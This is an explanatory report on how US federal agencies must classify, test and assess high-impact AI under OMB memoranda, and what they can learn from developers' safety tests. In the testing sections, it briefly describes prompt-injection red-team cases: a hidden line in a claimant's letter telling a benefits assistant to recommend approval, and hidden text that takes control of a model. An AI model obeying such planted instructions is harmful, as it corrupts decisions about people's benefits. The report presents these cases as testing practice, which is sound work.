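# Government use of AI: what US agencies must do, and what they can learn from developers' safety tests

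## Who sets the rules and who holds the test results

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect invasive bullfrogs, estimate veterans' risk of suicide and answer the public's questions through a chatbot. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) takes these examples from the lists of AI uses that agencies publish. A faulty bullfrog detector would do little harm, but some other uses can seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda that bind agencies on how they use and buy AI. For the uses that can seriously affect rights or safety, OMB requires agencies to test the system before putting it into service, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards.

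Many of the newer systems run on general-purpose models that private companies train. Those companies test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and hold most of the results. An agency can therefore have to assure the public that a system is safe when a company holds much of the evidence.

### Statutes, orders and memoranda

The rules for agencies differ in legal force. A statute is an act of Congress, and it generally stands until Congress repeals it or it reaches an expiry date that Congress set. An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke an order, and Congress can nullify one that rests on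 delegated power.

An OMB memorandum sits below both. Friedler and Selbst describe the AI memoranda as binding guidance for agencies and as "intermediate instruments" that are detailed enough for an agency to act on and OMB to check the result, but general enough to cover both a frog detector and a suicide-risk model. They bind only the government, however. OMB's director, Vought (2025), stated in a footnote to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) that the memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. So if an agency skips a test and then wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the memorandum itself gives that person little basis to sue, although discrimination law or administrative law may offer other grounds. Companies that train models have no obligations under the memorandum either,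 so OMB can tell agencies what to find out before they buy a model but can't use a memorandum of this kind to make the companies provide the information.

### How the current rules came about

In December 2020, President Trump's first administration issued Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), which set out principles for civilian agencies and left the detail to later policy guidance. The AI in Government Act of 2020 became law the same month. The act, which appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI. Each agency then had 180 days to publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a statement that it neither uses AI nor expects to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for a decade.

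The 270 days ran out in September 2021 with no memorandum. OMB had still not issued one in December 2022, when Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act. The Act directed OMB to take account of the principles in Executive Order 13960, to have agencies keep public inventories of their AI uses, and to develop a means of bringing AI contracts into line with the guidance. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed OMB to write required minimum practices for uses that affect rights or safety. It also made developers of the most powerful models report test results to the government. OMB issued the memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10; Young, 2024), on 28 March 2024, about two and a half years late. It required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who oversees its AI use, and to follow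 minimum practices wherever AI affected rights or safety.

President Trump rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the stated policy. M-24-10 stayed in force because it was also based on the two statutes. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, on using AI, and issued a companion memo, M-25-22, on buying AI.

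Friedler and Selbst find more continuity than change between the Biden and Trump memoranda. Friedler helped with the Biden memorandum while working at the White House, so she has some stake in its legacy, but the texts support the claim. M-25-21 keeps the Chief AI Officers, the yearly inventories and the rule that an agency must stop using a high-risk system that fails the minimum practices. Congress requires OMB to issue a memorandum and keep it up to date, but neither act contains a general duty to test an AI system before using it. That duty survived a change of president because the new OMB chose to keep it, and a later OMB could drop it. The statutory provision on aligning contracts with OMB's guidance expires on 23 December 2027.

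The most recent presidential order on the subject, Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in websites, reports, policy documents and correspondence. The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. That definition is presumably broad enough to include one of the risk scores that Friedler and Selbst found at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which consists of logistic regressions, ordinary statistical formulas.

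Agencies need not rewrite older documents, so M-25-21 still says "AI", and anyone searching federal material has to try both terms. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both on State and Energy department pages in early December. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points to the part of the order that could matter later, which gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. Only Congress can adopt one, and the effect on agencies would depend on the drafting. The two AI statutes and the OMB memoranda take their definition from a 2019 defence act, so amending only section 9401(3) would not change their scope.

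### Who can see what

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits buys an assistant that summarises claim files. A software firm, the vendor, sells it, and has built it on a model that another company, the developer, trained. (Sometimes one company is both.)

The agency knows its claimants and files, so it can compare the summaries with the originals and learn from appeals when a summary left out evidence that mattered. But it will often have no access to the model's code, weights (the numbers that training produces) or training data. In M-25-21, OMB requires an agency without that access to test in other ways, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. These methods can show how the product handles the agency's cases, but they are of little use for finding out what the underlying model would do under pressure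 that nobody at the agency thought to apply.

The vendor knows what standing instructions it gives the model and what filters it has added, and it may also have the usage logs, depending on the contract. A vendor that only resells the model may know little more than the agency. The developer has the model, the training records and the internal test results, including unfavorable ones. It usually publishes some of these results in a system card, a document that describes a model's capabilities, tests, limits and safeguards.

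Two other parties examine the model rather than the benefits assistant. The first is the government evaluator, chiefly the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), which tests frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time). It depends heavily on what developers agree to show it. The second is an outside auditor hired by the developer. On the day of the renaming order, the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Arnold & Porter summarise it as four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board that receives the reports. An auditor under this accord may see a great deal, but its findings go to the board, and an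 agency that bought the benefits assistant doesn't automatically get a copy.

### What a safety test is

In a safety test, a tester gives a model tasks or provocations under known conditions, then records and scores its behavior. The tests that matter most here measure different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence of how the model would do on the others.

A *capability test* measures what a model can do, whether or not it normally would. Evaluators might put it in a simulated company network, tell it to take control, and count how many attempts succeed. A high score is a bad result because it suggests the model could do more harm. Evaluators often switch off the model's refusals before the test, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

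In a *red-team exercise*, people try to make the model misbehave. With the benefits assistant, a tester might hide a line in a claimant's letter telling the software to recommend approval, then check whether the software follows that instruction in its summary. The exercise produces a list of attacks that worked. An empty list is weak evidence that the model is safe, since the testers may have had too little time or skill.

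A *safeguard test* checks a particular protection. For example, a developer might put a filter in front of its model to block requests for help with chemical weapons. The tester sends 500 dangerous requests in varied wording and 500 harmless chemistry questions. If the filter lets through 10 of the dangerous requests, it misses 2 per cent. If it stops 40 of the harmless questions, it wrongly blocks 8 per cent. Both figures are necessary because a filter could catch every dangerous request simply by blocking everything.

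In *pre-release testing*, a model's developer, a government body or an outside evaluator tests the model before the developer releases it. OMB uses *pre-deployment testing* to mean an agency's own test of one use of AI before putting that use into service, which may come months or years after the model's release.

### Customer and overseer

The government deals with developers as both a customer and an overseer. As a customer, it wants to know whether a product suits a particular job, such as accurately summarising claim files, including badly scanned ones. As an overseer, it wants to know whether a model endangers the public, whoever uses it. A finding that the model can break into company networks is central to oversight, but it doesn't show whether the model's summaries are accurate.

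OMB made much the same distinction when it set the scope of M-25-21. The memorandum excludes agencies' regulation of other people's AI and their assessments of an AI product whose provider is the target of an enforcement action. Vought gives the example of an agency examining a tool to see whether it breaks the law, which the memorandum does not cover. The memorandum would apply if the agency used the tool to assess a different target.

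An agency that buys AI gets its legal right to information from the contract. Under M-25-22, as the law firm Hunton summarises it, agencies must make sure that contracts let them regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system's performance and risks. In December 2025, OMB went further for large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Its guidance on buying them covers system cards, and according to Kraus, agencies may ask for more for certain uses, including the vendor's standing instructions to the model, its safety filters and its bias evaluations. A vendor that wants the sale has a reason to provide this information, and once it signs the contract it has a duty to provide what it agreed to. But that duty covers only what is in the contract, and a vendor that is not the developer can promise only what it can itself obtain. The December 2025 guidance expires after two years, in the same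 month as the statutory provision on contracts.

Under federal rules, the overseer mostly depends on developers to share information voluntarily. Executive Order 14110, which compelled developers to share information, is no longer in force. Its nearest successor is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security. The order creates a category of covered frontier models, which the National Security Agency designates for their advanced cyber capabilities, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not require licensing or clearance before release. It only encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure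 access to a model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). California, New York and the European Union have their own reporting laws.

The two roles require some of the same information. If a developer's red team discovers that hidden text in an uploaded document can take control of the model, both the overseer and a benefits agency whose claimants upload documents will want to know. But the agency's right to be told depends on its contract, and whatever CAISI learns from testing the same model comes through a separate arrangement with the developer. Arnold & Porter expects that procurement terms may come to include voluntary commitments such as those in the September accord. That would let agencies, as customers, enforce some of what developers now offer the overseer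 voluntarily.

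## Deciding whether a government use of AI is high-impact

Before the disability agency asks its vendor for anything, it has to classify its planned use of the assistant. In M-25-21, OMB requires seven minimum practices only for high-impact AI, including a test before deployment and an impact assessment. If the agency concludes that its use isn't high-impact, it doesn't have to follow these practices, but it still has duties under privacy, security and discrimination law. Agencies classify uses rather than products, so the same software can be high-impact in one office and not in another.

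The agency first checks whether the memorandum covers the use. It then checks whether the use is in one of the fifteen categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, and whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Most disputes are about what "principal basis" means.

### Uses outside the memorandum

M-25-21 applies to almost every executive-branch body, including independent regulators, and to AI that a contractor runs for an agency. OMB does not exclude any system from its definition of AI for being too simple, but it does exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. For example, a formula that has learned from past claims to flag likely fraud counts as AI, but a program that rejects every claim filed after a deadline does not.

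Besides the exclusions for regulation and for enforcement targets, Vought excluded the development of tests and standards for the general public or the whole government, which presumably includes much of CAISI's work. He also excluded basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a particular AI application for an agency. The memorandum therefore covers a government scientist who builds a model to sort patients at a veterans' hospital, but not one who uses a model to study how proteins fold.

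Everyday office software is a harder case. OMB took its definition of "AI system" from the Advancing American AI Act, and that definition leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor. But the exception appears only there. The provisions on scope and on high-impact uses refer to "AI" and contain no such exception. So if a claims examiner used the summary button in a word processor to decide whom to refuse, the agency couldn't safely rely on it. (For spell-checking the question hardly matters, since nobody decides a claim on the strength of it.)

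Intelligence agencies and the Defense Department have partial exemptions. Elements of the intelligence community don't have to apply the high-impact rules, though OMB encourages them to, and they don't have to publish an inventory of their uses. This exemption covers all of an intelligence agency's AI uses, even its hiring software. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory but not from the minimum practices. If it screens civilian job applicants with AI on an ordinary personnel system, it has to decide whether that use is high-impact, like any other agency.

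The Defense Department's compliance will be hard for outsiders to check. M-24-10 required agencies to publish yearly totals of the AI uses they did not inventory individually, including how many affected rights or safety. M-25-21 has no such requirement, although the department must still publish summaries of its classification decisions and waivers.

### What governs national security systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. The statute defines such a system, roughly, as one that handles classified information or that the government uses for intelligence, military command or weapons. Routine payroll and personnel systems generally don't qualify.

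Vought referred agencies to other policies for these systems, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence community's ethics principles. National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, was also in place in April 2025. Its accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and required risk management for others.

President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in these systems. The policy should be as consistent as possible with rules such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate", which gives its drafters wide discretion. As of early December, there is no public report that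 the policy exists.

In the meantime, NSPM-11 requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. It doesn't list high-impact uses or require an impact assessment or an appeal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum revoked certain Biden-era restrictions. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses its assurances about rights as lip service. That may be too harsh, because the missing policy could still supply procedures. For now, the memorandum tells agencies to respect civil liberties but doesn't specify how they should show that they have.

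A department can fill the gap itself. The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the directive adopts M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI and applies to the department's intelligence elements and national security systems. The department's Chief AI Officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception is consistent with law and governmentwide policy.

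### The fifteen presumed categories

If the memorandum covers a use, the agency compares it with OMB's list. In shortened form, the categories are:

- (a) safety-critical functions of infrastructure, government facilities, emergency services, food safety and traffic control
- (b) movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
- (c) attack or active defense that could seriously injure people
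- (d) transport, design or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents
- (e) design, construction or testing of equipment or infrastructure whose failure would endanger safety
- (f) medical devices, diagnosis and treatment, and the allocation of care under public insurance
- (g) access to government facilities, and their security
- (h) sanctions and controls on trade, exports, investment or shipping
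- (i) blocking, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech
- (j) law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media and informing bail or parole decisions
- (k) risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or residence
- (l) biometric identification that picks individuals out of a crowd in public spaces
- (m) applications for critical federal services and benefits, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties
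- (n) terms of federal employment, including screening, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal
- (o) translation that is legally binding or directly informs an agency decision

The benefits assistant would come under (m). The list is not exhaustive, so a use that is not on it is still high-impact if it meets the general definition.

OMB drafted the presumption awkwardly. Section 6 of the memorandum applies it to AI in these categories "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". It makes more sense to presume that any use in these categories is high-impact, and to let the agency rebut that by showing that the AI is not a principal basis. Section 4 supports this reading because it requires a written explanation for any use "in these categories" that the agency decides is not high-impact, and a footnote gives the lack of a principal basis as a reason why such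 a use might fall outside the definition. If section 6 were read literally, an agency that believes its tool merely assists an official would have nothing to rebut, so doubtful cases would go unexplained.

### What counts as a principal basis

AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests:

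- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

For a use to be high-impact, the decision needs to have only one kind of effect on one interest. In most of the listed categories, the effect is obvious. For example, refusing someone a disability benefit affects their access to a government service. It is harder to judge how much the AI's output contributed to the decision.

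OMB didn't define "principal basis", but it wrote "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, so a decision can have several. An AI output can be one of them, alongside a medical report and an interview. Homeland Security's directive forbids relying *solely* on AI outputs to make an arrest or deny a benefit, and MeriTalk reports that translation and transcription don't count as relying solely on AI. A use can comply with that rule and still be high-impact. For example, a machine translation of an asylum interview is not the sole basis for refusing asylum, but it directly informs the decision and comes under category (o).

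Vought wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action". If human oversight exempted a use, an agency could avoid the minimum practices by having an employee approve every output without reading it.

To rebut the presumption, an appropriate official must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing that the use doesn't meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer doesn't have to approve this decision, but can revisit it at any time and declare the use high-impact. The agency must track its decisions centrally, give them to OMB on request and publish a summary of each one with its justification. These records matter because reclassifying a use as not high-impact can remove all seven duties, and some agencies reclassified uses near the April 2026 deadline for meeting them.

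### Pilots

OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. When possible, the agency must let people who may interact with the AI opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. Finally, the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

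The memorandum sets no limit on how many people a trial can cover or how long it can last. A three-month trial in one benefits office would clearly qualify, and a two-year trial across half the country would be hard to defend, but the memorandum gives little guidance on cases in between. The opt-out is also narrower than it looks, because someone whose file the AI reads may never "interact" with it in the ordinary sense. OMB doesn't make clear whether that person gets a choice.

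The exemption doesn't alter the classification, so once the pilot ends the agency has to meet the minimum practices or stop. (Waivers of particular practices are a separate procedure.)

### One category where there used to be two

M-24-10 divided risky uses of AI into two classes. Safety-impacting AI could endanger life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Rights-impacting AI affected a particular person's or organization's rights, opportunities or access to services, and it carried additional duties. A use could be in both classes, and a model that estimates veterans' risk of suicide might well be. M-25-21 has one class with one set of practices, which is simpler but drops the separate tier of protection for rights.

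M-24-10 already used the phrase "principal basis" in defining both classes, but its presumption was broader. It presumed that a listed use fell into one of those classes if the AI would control or significantly influence the outcome, so an agency with an influential tool had to rebut the presumption. Under the literal reading of M-25-21's section 6, the agency can argue that the tool isn't covered in the first place.

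### The hiring memo and the objection to it

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has since published a detailed interpretation, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). The document, which OPM's director, Scott Kupor, sent to agency heads on 27 August, urges them to use more AI in hiring. The average federal hire takes 87 days, against a target of 80. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies too often treated any AI in hiring as high-impact.

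Kupor argues that an output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. To reconcile this with OMB's rule on oversight, he says that human review alone doesn't exempt a use, but independent review gives the decision its own justification. He calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision in its documented workflow. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, the use is high-impact regardless of the official procedure.

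OPM therefore considers four uses generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files for problems before a final offer, and analyzing completed hiring in aggregate. Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) notes that OPM would in most cases treat AI in final hiring decisions, promotions and discipline as high-impact. OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but they are not OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails where they conflict with it.

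Gabe Menchaca, a Biden-era OMB official now at the Niskanen Center think tank, told Federal News Network that agencies tend to wait for OPM's permission before they experiment, so the guidance should help. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also welcomed the clear instructions. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he objected that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without being subject to the minimum practices. His main example was applicant evaluation, where summaries and recommendations will "pretty logically" have a big influence on who gets the job. He said several agencies had already used similar reasoning in their latest inventories.

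M-25-21 partly supports OPM's reading. Under its footnote on principal basis, AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without making the use high-impact. In the section on risk, OMB recognizes that AI can cause harm when it "merely informs" a decision, but it didn't make influence the threshold for the minimum practices. In its broadest form, then, Anex-Ries's objection is more to OMB's definition than to OPM's reading of it.

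OPM is less convincing when it replaces "basis" with "justification". Suppose an AI summary opens with a two-year gap in an applicant's work history. The official would otherwise have overlooked the gap, but now rejects the applicant for lack of recent experience. The file justifies the rejection, but the summary was arguably a principal basis for it too. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact even if the AI output is only one of the principal bases for a decision.

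OPM partly deals with this by adding the condition that the official should be one who would reach the same result from the source documents alone. That is a demanding standard, and a signed form can't show that anyone has met it. An agency could test this by giving a sample of applications to a second official who doesn't see the AI's output, then comparing the two officials' decisions. OPM asks for sampling to establish that the tool is accurate, but doesn't ask for this comparison.

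The condition is also in some tension with the memo's purpose. A tool can legitimately save officials time by finding the relevant page of a long résumé. But much of the possible saving comes from officials not reading the rest, and the more time an agency saves this way, the harder it is to claim that they reviewed the record independently.

### One résumé tool used in three ways

Suppose 400 people apply for a budget analyst's job that requires a year of relevant experience, and the agency has a tool that reads résumés. Category (n) covers pre-employment screening, and rejection affects access to employment. The agency still has to determine whether the tool's output is a principal basis for rejecting applicants.

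If the tool only highlights passages that seem to show relevant experience, and a personnel specialist reads every application and records a reason based on it, the use is not high-impact. Starr gives a similar example. An official must still document this for the Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The use would become high-impact if specialists began routinely reading only the highlighted passages, because an applicant who described the right experience in unusual words could then lose out because the tool missed it.

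Now suppose the tool labels 250 applicants unqualified and drafts a reason for each, and the specialist approves the whole batch in three hours, or about 43 seconds per person. This use is high-impact under both OMB's text and OPM's reading. Although a human formally made all 250 decisions, the use qualifies because the AI supplied the reasons and the specialist didn't have time to check them.

Finally, suppose the tool scores the 150 qualified applicants from 0 to 100, and the hiring manager carefully reads only the ten highest-scoring applications. This use is also high-impact, because the scores ruled out the other 140 applicants. If the agency can't trace the scores to its adopted scoring plan and the applicants' own answers, OPM agrees that the scores are likely to be a principal basis, even if an official certifies them.

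The two texts may differ on traceable scores. OPM would typically not count a score as a principal basis if an official can trace it to the plan, review its derivation, "including in summary form", and certify the result after considering the whole application package. An agency might take that as permission to check only a summary of the 150 scores. Under M-25-21, the score would still be a principal basis for passing over the 140, however well the agency had documented it. The agency should therefore classify the use as high-impact. It could still use the tool, as OPM reminds agencies, but it would have to test it first.

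## Testing, assessing and approving a high-impact use

Once the disability agency classifies its claims assistant as high-impact, it must carry out the seven minimum practices in M-25-21. It must test the assistant and complete an impact assessment before putting it into service. After that, it must monitor the assistant, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight with a fail-safe, offer review and appeals to the people the assistant affects, and take feedback from staff and the public.

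Some of these duties are stricter than others. Friedler and Selbst point out that agencies must test, but need to take public feedback only "where appropriate". Vought attached similar qualifiers to monitoring ("where feasible"), appeals ("when appropriate") and the fail-safe ("when practicable"). An agency that relies on one of these phrases should write down why, so that others can later tell a deliberate exception from an oversight.

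OMB also didn't set passing standards, such as how many errors a claims assistant may make, or of what kind. Friedler and Selbst's explanation is that OMB has one small technical office for thousands of uses and little expertise in most of the subjects, so it requires steps it can check rather than results. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine questions on risk management for each deployed high-impact use, and seven of them are multiple choice. An agency can publicly report that it tested a tool without disclosing what it found, so anyone judging the work needs the agency's own files.

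### Pre-deployment testing

M-25-21 requires tests and risk mitigation plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". For the claims assistant, the agency could collect typical past claims, including handwritten letters and bad scans. Experienced examiners would mark the facts that matter in each file, and testers would check whether the assistant's summaries include them. Before testing, the agency should decide which errors are serious (omitting a diagnosis is worse than misspelling a hospital's name) and what error rate would stop the launch. If it sets the limit after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that the product meets.

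The sources of risk Vought listed can serve as a checklist for the test cases. They include misleading outputs, discrimination, deliberate manipulation and use of a tool for a purpose it doesn't suit. He also noted that harm can occur when software "silently declines to take an action", for example, if the assistant skipped an attachment it couldn't read.

Tests need to cover the examiners as well as the AI. In M-24-10, OMB advised agencies to take account of the human operators as well as the technology, but it left that advice out of the 2025 text. The advice is still good, because even an accurate summary can lead examiners to worse decisions if they stop opening the file. The agency can check for this by comparing decisions made with and without the summary, as in the hiring example.

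A good test record identifies the product version and settings, describes the test cases and how testers scored them, and reports every result, including failures. It also matches each serious failure to a step in the mitigation plan. A weak record typically covers only a vendor demonstration on clean documents and gives a single average score.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors also struggle to tell at what stage of a purchase the assessments should happen. M-25-21 requires the test before deployment, which can be long after the agency has signed a contract and lost some of its power to demand changes. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has a directive on its own AI (GSA, 2026) that calls for considering risk assessment findings when deciding what to buy.

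### Testing without access to the model

For most products built on a commercial model, an agency has to rely on OMB's alternative testing methods, such as querying the service or having the vendor run the agency's test data and return the results.

Querying works well for anything that shows up in the outputs. Testers can measure errors on realistic claims, submit the same file ten times to see whether the summary changes, or alter only the claimant's name to see whether the tone changes. They can also hide instructions in a letter to see whether the assistant follows them. But they learn only about the inputs they try, so they will miss a failure on a rare combination of two illnesses if no test file contains it. Querying also rarely shows why a failure occurred, so the agency can't be sure that a fix for one example covers similar ones. And the vendor may change the model or its settings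 after the test, so staff may use a different service from the one tested.

Giving data to the vendor allows a larger test, and an agency can do it before it has an account or a contract. But the vendor runs the test, so it could run the files several times and return the best set of results, leave out the files that crashed, or adjust the product to suit the files. The agency can limit this by sending the files without the correct answers, asking for every raw output instead of a score, and rerunning a random sample itself.

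The agency should also withhold some test files from the vendor. If a vendor trains its product on the test cases, the product may do well on them and badly on new claims, a problem called overfitting. In the memorandum's advice on procurement, OMB encourages agencies to check for this "where practicable", but the check isn't one of the minimum practices.

Real claim files contain medical and financial details, so sending them to a vendor is a privacy risk. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that OMB explain how agencies should consider privacy when they evaluate models that contain sensitive information. According to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*, GAO also asked for measures of AI's effects on privacy. Agencies can reduce the risk by removing identifying details or writing artificial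 claims, although artificial claims tend to be tidier than real ones.

Neither method gives the agency the developer's own test results. The results the vendor returns are only the product's outputs on the agency's data. M-25-21 does not entitle an agency to the developer's red-team findings or to its records of how the model behaved in training. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) seems to have understood its position this way. In its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), HHS expected that it might ask vendors to "voluntarily" update their documentation or testing to bring existing uses into compliance. For new purchases, an agency can negotiate for more in the contract.

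OMB's two examples aren't exhaustive, so an agency may also use a system card or an outside evaluator's report. Either could help the agency decide what to test. For instance, if a system card reports that the model sometimes follows instructions in hidden text, the agency should put a lot of hidden text in its test claims.

### An invented example: the fraud detector

The figures in this example are invented. A benefits agency tests a fraud detection tool on 10,000 past claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The tool catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones.

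| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

So 490 of the 670 flags, or 73 per cent, are wrong. This happens because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, and 5 per cent of a very large group is more than 90 per cent of a small one. The vendor could still truthfully call the tool 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 9,490 claims correctly. (A tool that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate.)

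The vendor's choice of test cases can hide the problem. On a test set of 500 fraudulent and 500 honest claims, the same tool would produce 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so only about 5 per cent of the flags would be wrong. An agency given such a figure needs to ask what share of the test cases were fraudulent, then recalculate the figure for its own caseload.

Whether 490 wrong flags are acceptable depends on what happens after a file is flagged. If the file goes to an investigator while payments continue, the tool may be worth having, because 27 per cent of the files it selects are fraudulent, compared with 2 per cent of files picked at random. If the agency suspends payments, 490 people who did nothing wrong lose income while they wait.

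The agency might be able to make the tool flag claims more cautiously, so that it catches, say, 70 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest claims. It would then make 98 wrong flags instead of 490, but miss 60 frauds instead of 20. M-25-21 doesn't settle which setting is better, so an official has to choose and explain the choice.

An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. If 1,000 of the honest claimants submitted translated documents and the tool wrongly flagged 200 of them, their error rate would be 20 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for the other 8,800. The overall rate would still be 5 per cent.

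### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the disability agency tests its claims assistant on 300 files and finds no serious omissions. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

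By the statistical *rule of three*, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 such trials, the limit is about 1 per cent, a rate that would mean 400 serious omissions a year in an office that handles 40,000 claims annually. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the agency would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

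The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real workload. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten claims are closer to ten trials than to 300. The rule is also little help in estimating the risk of deliberate attacks, because a claimant who finds the one hidden instruction that works can use it every time and tell others.

### The impact assessment

The agency has to complete the assessment before deployment and update it periodically afterwards. M-25-21 requires seven parts:

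- **Purpose and expected benefit**, with metrics or qualitative analysis, compared with the agency's existing process
- **Data and model capability**, with a summary of the data behind the system's design, training, testing and operation, and why it suits the purpose
- **Potential impacts** on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, including the impact of *not* using AI, with planned mitigation
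- **Reassessment**, with a schedule and the procedure after a significant modification
- **Costs**, with direct costs and any expected savings
- **Independent review**, with the reviewer's comments
- **Risk acceptance**, with the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The comparison in the first part is narrower than it was under M-24-10. Friedler and Selbst note that the earlier memo required agencies to show that AI was better suited to the task than alternative strategies, and they are unsure whether OMB meant the new wording to change the substance. Read literally, the new wording only requires the disability agency to compare the assistant with the way examiners work today. The agency doesn't have to consider whether a better claim form would save as much time.

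The second part is difficult for an agency that buys a commercial model. The agency must summarize the training data but may have no access to it, and OMB allows alternative methods only for testing. In practice, the agency will summarize whatever the vendor or developer discloses. It should also state what they didn't disclose, so that an official who accepts the risk knows that part of the assessment relies on a marketing document.

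Under the *Department of Labor Compliance Plan* (Kuppa, 2025), for example, the Chief AI Officer's staff analyze a proposed use with the office requesting it, then take their findings to the department's civil rights, privacy, disability, human resources, data, procurement and legal offices. An Impact Assessment Form records the outcome. If the Chief AI Officer's staff and the requesting office can't agree, the department doesn't authorize the use, and the requesting office has to revise its plans.

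### Independent review and the signature

The reviewer must come from inside the agency and must not have helped develop the system. M-25-21 requires no other form of independence, so on its wording the reviewer could report to the same manager as the project team. The reviewer can't veto the use, but the agency has to include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and show them to the person who accepts the risk. That person may disagree with the comments.

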